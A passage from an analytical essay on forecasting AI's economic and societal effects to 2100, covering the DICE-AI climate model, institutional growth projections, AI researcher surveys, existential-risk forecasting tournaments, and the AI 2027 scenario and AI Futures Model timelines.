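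By subtraction, AI saves about 8 GtCO2 elsewhere in the first scenario and 12 in the second. Both savings are almost exactly 10 percent of what emissions would otherwise be, the limit that Ye and colleagues set. In the model, then, an AI that more than doubles economic growth is no better at finding ways to cut emissions than one that barely changes growth. This is hard to believe, since faster research should also improve batteries, reactors and carbon capture. Ye and colleagues calculate that to cancel its own effect, AI would have to lower the economy's carbon intensity by about 28 percent in the ICT-like scenario or 90 percent in the revolution scenario, and they consider the second figure unrealistic.

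Emissions in the original DICE run are high even without AI. In 2100 they exceed the 55 GtCO2 in the highest of the new scenarios for the next IPCC assessment, in which governments roll back climate policy. The revolution scenario comes closer to the 126 GtCO2 of an older scenario, SSP5-8.5. Hausfather reports that the scenario developers now consider emissions that high implausible, given cheap renewables, existing policies and recent trends. Very fast economic growth might change that judgement, but it would also make clean energy easier to afford.

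The low carbon price is especially implausible in the revolution scenario. Ye and colleagues' published figures for a 2°C target imply world output of about $3,300 trillion in 2100, compared with about $900 trillion in the ICT-like scenario. With low abatement, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 would do over $4,000 of damage, yet emitters would pay about $43. A world that rich could afford to cut emissions further and would have a strong reason to. With the carbon tax that maximises welfare, the revolution scenario reaches zero emissions by 2100 and 3.3°C of warming, and climate costs offset only about 1 percent of AI's benefits.

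### Why climate policy raises AI investment

In DICE-AI, strict climate policy raises investment in AI, even if AI increases emissions. With low abatement, the planner puts 3.3 percent of output into AI in 2100 in the ICT-like scenario and 5.1 percent in the revolution scenario. Under a 2°C limit, the shares rise to 3.7 and 12.7 percent.

Ye and colleagues explain that warming reduces the future return on AI capital, so climate policy protects AI investment. But damage at 4.2°C is only about 6 percent of output, even before AI reduces it. That seems far too small to explain the difference between 12.7 and 5.1 percent.

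The design of the low-abatement run suggests another explanation. The planner cannot raise the carbon price, but knows how much harm emissions will do and can limit them by building less AI capital. Private investors facing a $43 carbon price would have little reason to hold back, so they would probably invest more than the planner does, and emissions would be higher than the model projects. The result shows what a well-informed planner should do under bad climate policy, so it is a poor guide to how companies would respond to better policy.

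The planner also invests implausibly large sums at the start, as in GATE. In the revolution scenario with optimal climate policy, it invests roughly $20 trillion in AI in 2025. This estimate is derived from Ye and colleagues' figures for that year's spending on emission cuts and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Because the published figures are rounded, the amount could be anywhere from $14 trillion to $30 trillion, but actual investment was far below even $14 trillion.

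### What the simulations do not vary

Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to show how uncertain the emissions and temperatures are. They varied how much AI helps people adapt, how fast the AI sector's carbon intensity falls, and how much AI helps others cut emissions. They held each scenario's assumptions about how AI affects growth fixed, so the bands around the emissions curves leave out the largest uncertainty, as the distance between the two scenarios shows. They agree that the choice of growth scenario is the deeper uncertainty, but they give neither scenario a probability.

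In separate tests, other assumptions about climate damage changed the results greatly. With a milder damage formula, climate costs offset 5 percent of AI's benefits in the ICT-like scenario with low abatement. With a formula in which warming slows economic growth itself, they offset 106 percent, so AI leaves people slightly worse off. The estimate that climate costs offset about a fifth of the benefits therefore depends heavily on the choice of damage formula, which climate economists have long disputed and which has little to do with AI.

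DICE-AI models AI's effects on the economy but has no variable for AI capability. International Futures did score AI, but those scores did not affect its economy. In DICE-AI, a forecaster who expects general AI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2085 could represent their disagreement only by choosing different growth parameters.

The AI sector's production equation also fits recent AI progress poorly. In the run that reaches $51.5 trillion, AI capital grows 54-fold between 2020 and 2050, but because its exponent is 0.34, this raises AI output only about fourfold. The sector's technology, *A_AI*, improves no faster than labour productivity in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI has measured far faster growth in training computation and algorithmic efficiency.

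The original DICE already includes some of the gains that experts expect from AI, because its growth path comes partly from surveys of experts, some of whom study AI. Ye and colleagues allow for this by counting only AI output above the level implied by 2020 investment, but they cannot tell how much AI the experts assumed.

### Official and commercial projections

Economic institutions have also begun to include AI in their long-range projections, with much smaller effects.

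The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) starts from productivity growth of 0.8 percent a year. Its three AI scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2039, raise this to 1.4, 1.8 or 2.7 percent. The highest rate matches the fastest ten-year productivity growth on record for any economy.

Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* goes to 2060 and covers the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. The best of its four scenarios raises their output by 8 percent. The worst, in which AI disappoints investors, lowers it by 4 percent.

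*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, gives a single projection for the United States, in which AI raises output by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

| Projection | Final year | Effect of AI on output by then |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, world | 2039 | 9 to 30 percent higher |
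| Oxford Economics, G7 | 2060 | 4 percent lower to 8 percent higher |
| Arnon, United States | 2075 | 3.7 percent higher |
| DICE-AI, world | 2100 | 14 percent higher to about four times as high |

The World Bank figures in the table come from compounding the Bank's growth rates over fourteen years. The upper DICE-AI figure comes from the output totals implied by DICE-AI's investment data.

The World Bank's range is narrower than DICE-AI's mainly because its projections end sooner. Its top scenario adds 1.9 percentage points to yearly growth, close to the 2.3 points that DICE-AI's revolution scenario adds in 2100. If the World Bank's boost continued to the end of the century, output would also be about four times as high as without AI.

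Arnon instead expects AI to provide mostly a one-off gain as businesses adopt it. Growth then returns almost to its old rate, with a permanent increase of less than 0.04 percentage points. Continuing that path to 2100 would leave output less than 5 percent higher. This projection assumes that AI does a fixed set of tasks more cheaply and never takes over much of the research that produces further growth, whereas the revolution scenario assumes that AI keeps raising growth for the rest of the century. The two are hard to tell apart from the first few years of adoption data, because a one-off gain spread over a decade also looks like faster growth while it lasts.

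## Asking people: researcher surveys and the 2022 forecasting tournament

All the models so far depend on inputs chosen by judgement, such as thresholds and growth rates. A more direct approach is to ask many people when AI will reach the target and combine their answers. RAND did this with 82 people in 1964, using the Delphi method. The largest modern survey had 2,778 respondents, who never saw each other's answers.

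Surveys of AI researchers began soon after RAND's study. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series. Most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, as Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee recount in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*.

### From three answers to a curve

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known series of researcher surveys with several groups of co-authors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, which invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round covered six conferences and journals and offered $50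 for taking part. Of the people contacted, 15 percent responded.

The main target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, not when anyone will adopt it, assuming no major disruption to science.

Producing the published curve takes three steps.

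1. Each respondent gives three points on a personal curve. Half of them answer fixed-probability questions, which ask how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half answer fixed-year questions, which ask for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability questions were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve that closely fits those answers gives probabilities of 10, 50 and 88 percent at those dates.
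3. They average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always match a respondent's three answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve implied 99.98 percent. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, however, the combined result hardly changed.

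The averaging matters more, because one person who gives 2 percent and another who gives 98 percent produce the same average as two people who both give 50. In the survey's forecasts of when machines could do every job, Adamczewski found that many individual curves were close to 0 percent in 2100 and many others were close to 100 percent. The average for 2100 is a little under 50 percent, but few respondents believed the probability was near that.

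The later part of the curve is also partly extrapolated. People who answered the fixed-year questions about HLMI in 2023 gave no probability for any date after 2063, so their contribution to the 2100 figure comes from the fitted curve.

### Three rounds of answers

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
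| 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10 percent chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period. Surveying more conferences does not explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same dates as the rest.

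The figures for full automation are less reliable. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the movement from 2138 up to 2164 and then down to 2116 could be noise.

In the 2023 results, the average probability of HLMI reaches 80 percent in 2110, so it is slightly lower in 2100. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 round as the latest large survey. The published dates therefore don't reflect what researchers have learned from the last three years of AI progress.

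### Every task, but not every job?

Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. Yet its median forecast was 77 years later than HLMI's in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

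Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the gap must come mostly from the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs probably brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not.

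The 2016 answers about AI research support this explanation. Whether they were educated in Europe, Asia or North America, respondents put the automation of an AI researcher's job at least 80 years away, while the survey's median estimate for machines that could do every task, including AI research, was 45 years. Some respondents may also have predicted adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

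The form of the question matters almost as much. In 2023 the median predicted wait for HLMI was 17 years among respondents asked fixed-probability questions and 34 years among those asked fixed-year questions. The difference was larger for full automation. The typical fixed-probability respondent gave it a 50 percent chance within 70 years, while the typical fixed-year respondent gave it only a 10 percent chance within 50 years.

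Researchers can defend different dates when they are forecasting different things. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer was 2040. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, set the threshold at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a single group of respondents about several thresholds. The median forecast was 25 years until AI could do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for, and 50 years until it could do 99 percent.

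Adamczewski suggests combining the answers about tasks and jobs, since they concern nearly the same event. Combining them with the median instead of the average gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. A single date also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities between 1 and 60 percent.

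The change between survey rounds is more informative than any of the forecast dates, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. Researchers clearly came to expect faster AI progress, but the survey results don't establish whether to expect HLMI in 2047 or decades later.

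### Scoring the milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, many of which people can now check. Each date in the table is 2016 plus the median predicted wait.

| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players in 2019, but did not work from video |
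| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots can fold clothes, but usually more slowly than people |
| Write simple, readable Python code from a specification | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Translate most text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | By about 2023 for widely spoken languages |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not yet |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games |
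| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Late 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No clear case yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | By 2026 AI could prove major results, though people still chose many of the problems |

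The forecasts for games, translation and coding were good, with most milestones arriving on time or a few years early. The forecasts for robots were too optimistic. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* reports that household robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks.

The largest error was in mathematics. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. This took nine years instead of the expected 34, a ratio of about 0.3, whereas the RAND panel's translator and IQ machine took more than twice as long as expected.

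Researchers were still making the same mistake in 2023, when they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By 2026 AI could prove major results, but no AI-written novel had clearly become a bestseller.

Respondents were also slow to notice what AI could already do. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys than in the 2016 one. In 2023, respondents still expected AI to learn to write simple Python code and school essays in the future, a year after ChatGPT had started writing both. Researchers may have interpreted the tasks strictly, or may not have tried the latest systems. Either way, experts in one part of machine learning did not necessarily have an accurate picture of the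 rest.

### A tournament about the end of the world

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to get better answers by giving people more time, opponents to argue with and money for good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified by ranking in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies.

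The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. They then joined mixed teams, where each side tried to persuade the other, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Many questions were about whether an event would happen by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100.

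Forecasters are normally rewarded under a proper scoring rule, which compares their probabilities with what happened. This cannot work for human extinction by 2100, because most participants will be dead by then and nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other participants will say. Someone might put a risk at 10 percent but expect the superforecasters' median to be 1 percent. They would report both numbers, and their payment would depend on how close the 1 percent was to the actual median. The organisers also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

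Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to study the question, since good arguments should influence the others too. But it rewards them for knowing what the others think, and the whole group could be wrong. There is some evidence that people who do well at it also forecast better over short periods, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results of the 2022 tournament. A catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

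| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The last row uses the AI specialists among the experts. There were few of them, so the 95 percent confidence interval around their median runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent. Even so, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

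### Why nobody was persuaded

Some of the reasons were practical. Participants argued in written comments, often with anonymous teammates who replied days later, and many found the work tiring. One reader discussing the results noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

The groups also differed in background and in their views of AI. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts who already feared AI may have been more willing to spend months on the subject. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

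Disagreement about when AGI would arrive explains only part of the gap. The superforecasters put the chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed at 1 percent by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction caused by AI rose from about 0.2 to 1 percent, a third of the figure AI experts gave without that assumption. The remaining disagreement was about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

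Extinction forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they gave odds, with examples of very unlikely events to guide them, the median was 1 in 15 million. Tournament participants had more practice with probabilities, and many experts already had a number in mind, so the effect on them was probably smaller. But the organisers did not test this, and even a smaller effect could matter for a figure like 0.38 percent.

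### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

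| Achieved result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, but the experts were less wrong on all four results. One way to weigh this evidence is to divide the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters', which gives ratios from 2.2 to 3.7. All four results reflect the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, so together they favour the experts' view of AI by closer to what a single result would, perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and they would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

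Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and were further off than the superforecasters. Experts in both fields expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts' better results may therefore be due partly to general optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge of AI.

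Two simple rules matched or beat the typical participant. One assumed that nothing would change and the other extended the current trend. They did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about 2100 deserved more trust, but the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 was close to zero for every risk. This is only weak evidence that no connection exists. The forecasters' accuracy varied little, and the questions covered many subjects besides AI, such as hydrogen prices, where forecasting skill may not carry over to judging whether people could control a superintelligence.

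A survey about AI in 2025 had a similar result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue.

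The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts put the chance of that at 9 percent.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The 2022 forecasters made their last updates a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the tournament doesn't show how their views changed afterwards. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month or two. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing. Most of the questions are about 2030, 2040 or 2050 rather than 2100.

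Some of the forecasts were overtaken within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on a recent set of problems.

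The experts also disagree widely with each other. When asked how likely AI was to help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the middle half gave probabilities between 30 and 81 percent. A tenth gave 95 percent or more, and another tenth gave 10 percent or less.

The panel has had its own problem with wording. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, but changed the report after readers objected. The expected share of the panel choosing an outcome can be very different from the probability of that outcome. Someone who is certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid might expect the panel to split evenly and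 answer 50 percent for each.

A panel lets organisers ask the same people the same question again. In the eighth round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members for the first time repeated a question from 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. When a forecast changes, the organisers can check whether individuals changed their minds or different people answered, which Gordon and Helmer could not do with most of the RAND respondents. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the ninth round in May and June 2026, reports that experts and superforecasters both think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. The panel answered many of the risk questions under different assumptions about AI progress.

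### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Conditional forecasts can separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what effects that improvement will have. A forecast of a single date or growth rate combines the two. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for conditional forecasts of the US economy up to 2050.

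In their rapid scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The average economist gave this scenario a 14 percent chance and a moderate one 47 percent. In the moderate scenario, AI finishes coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots do basic household tasks. The AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' 61 percent.

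The table shows the median economist's forecasts, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| American economy in 2050 | Forecast given current beliefs about AI | Forecast if the rapid scenario occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Output | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Share of adults working or seeking work | 58% | 55% |

If the rapid scenario has a 14 percent chance and growth of 3.5 percent, growth in all other cases must average about 2.3 percent to give the overall forecast of 2.5 percent. The median economist therefore thinks that extraordinary AI would add a little over one percentage point to yearly growth. This figure is only approximate because the calculation treats medians as averages.

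GATE projects much faster growth, above 30 percent a year once AI has automated most tasks. The economists were unsure about the rapid scenario, but the upper end of their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was still only 7 percent. They wrote that companies would take decades to reorganise, that power plants and data centres are slow to build, and that an ageing population would hold growth back. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

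Those are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing for 2050, twenty years after robots could do nearly all physical work. Electricity and computers are limited precedents because people still had to do most tasks. But GATE leaves out many of the obstacles the economists listed. The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario can be scored only if it occurs by 2030, in which case growth over the following decade will be strong evidence about which view is right.

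## A scenario revised as evidence arrives: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Some forecasters expect AI to overtake the economists' rapid scenario well before 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lays out a timeline in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. The group has since built a quantitative model, the AI Futures Model, and revises its forecasts every few months.

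A forecast about the next few years matters for 2100 because, if it is right, superintelligent systems would arrive with more than seventy years of the century left. Population, economic output and emissions in those decades would depend on what the systems could do and who controlled them. Today's trends, and models fitted to them, would then be a poor guide to 2100.

### A story with a most likely year

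The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The published version has two endings, one where the race between companies and countries continues and one where it slows down. More than a dozen tabletop exercises, where players acted out the development of AGI, also shaped the plot. These exercises start in April 2027, just after a company has built a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says this is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to robust, since governments might then consider extreme moves.

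Unlike most scenario writers, Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy. But 2027 was only the most likely single year, and their medians were later. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 10 percent and 2030 8 percent has a median of 2030, even though 2027 is the most likely year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's text in a livelier style, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. He suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events have about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

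The team published a separate model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. They had nearly finished the story before the model's main data came out, so the plot did not come from the model. The model gave a range of possible dates, and the team could pick out the simulations that matched the story's pace and compare them with real progress.

### Doublings that get shorter

The data came from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. METR estimates how long human experts need for a set of software tasks, mostly by timing them, and then tests a model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

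A forecaster turns this into a date by choosing the horizon at which AI could replace programmers, counting the doublings needed to reach it and estimating how long each will take. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and treats a working year as 2,000 hours. The 5.5-month and 4-month doubling times are estimates that Kokotajlo has used, while the 10 percent reduction is for illustration.

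| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Every doubling takes 4 months | Starts at 5.5 months, each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| One working year | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Three working years | 5.8 years | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 working years | 8.1 years | 5.9 years | 3.9 years |

In the last column, the doublings take at most 55 months in total, after which the horizon is infinite. The required horizon therefore matters much less than it does with constant doublings. This helps because Kokotajlo is unsure whether replacing programmers requires a horizon of one month or 100 years at 80 percent reliability.

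The full models are just as sensitive to this choice. With median settings, the original model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they did not. In the December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029 for automated coding if doubling times shrank and 2034 if they stayed constant. A constant doubling time of about four months, the faster recent pace, gave 2030.

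The main outside criticism of the original equations came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, who objected that the assumption of shrinking doubling times had little support in the data and largely determined the result. Under that assumption, even the current ability of AI hardly affected the forecast. In the table's terms, starting from a horizon of one second instead of one hour would delay the one-year horizon by more than five years with constant doubling times, but by only about one year with shrinking ones. A graph the team had shared also did not match its model.

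The team replied with a theoretical argument about the shape of the curve. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, which cannot happen if every doubling takes the same amount of time. This is a good argument that doubling times will shrink at some point, but it does not show that they have started to shrink or how quickly they will, and the forecast depends on both.

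The team conceded several other faults. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges the error in the graph. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says the old equations ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research effort would permanently double the pace of software progress. A bug also made the model exaggerate how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers.

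With Eli Lifland's median settings, the replacement model moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated speed-up from early AI systems. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computation to run experiments, and revised settings each added about a year. Most of the change came from correcting the model rather than from slower-than-expected AI progress.

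### From automated coding to automated research

In the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, AI passes a series of milestones as effective compute rises.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research, making human researchers unnecessary |
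| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is further above the best people than they are above a typical professional, by a factor of two |

Like Davidson's takeoff model, it lets AI speed up AI research. The central equations are:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

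yearly growth in software efficiency = research effort × S^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency, the algorithmic part of effective compute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Experiment throughput depends on coding and the computation available for experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the December settings, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one.

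Before the Automated Coder arrives, the main feedback loop runs through coding. Higher effective compute lets AI write more of the code, which gets experiments running sooner and so improves software. This loop weakens because extra programmers, human or artificial, soon have to wait for chips. Further acceleration then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. In the model, AI replaces each researcher once it chooses experiments better than that person does, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when it has replaced them all.

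Progress then speeds up without more chips if each doubling of effective compute raises research taste by more than β doublings. With Lifland's settings, this happened in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. Growth in the supply of chips can still lead to superintelligence, but more slowly.

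The model combines these equations with other evidence to estimate the difficulty of its first milestone, the Automated Coder. At first, it derived the effective compute needed to reach that milestone from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, based on coding uplift and revenue.

### Programmers' speed and companies' sales

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

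months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Reaching that milestone would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. The full model also includes changes in computation and feedback from automated research.

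Uplift is closer to what is being forecast than a time horizon is, but it is hard to measure. A METR study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, a current uplift of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

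The doubling time also relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this means a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because one newer model was unusually strong and partly because colleagues he trusts expected slower growth. If employees exaggerate by a constant factor, much of the trend still holds, but the surveys could mistake their growing enthusiasm for higher productivity.

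A reader commenting on the August update asked how a speed-up, however large, could show that a company no longer needs programmers. A company could speed up enormously and still need people for one small task. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so it cannot be used to test that assumption.

The revenue method relates a leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses a company's annualised revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, finds the corresponding score and uses the model to calculate when AI will reach it. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The AI Futures Project expected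 revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is encouraging, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

### How the story has fared

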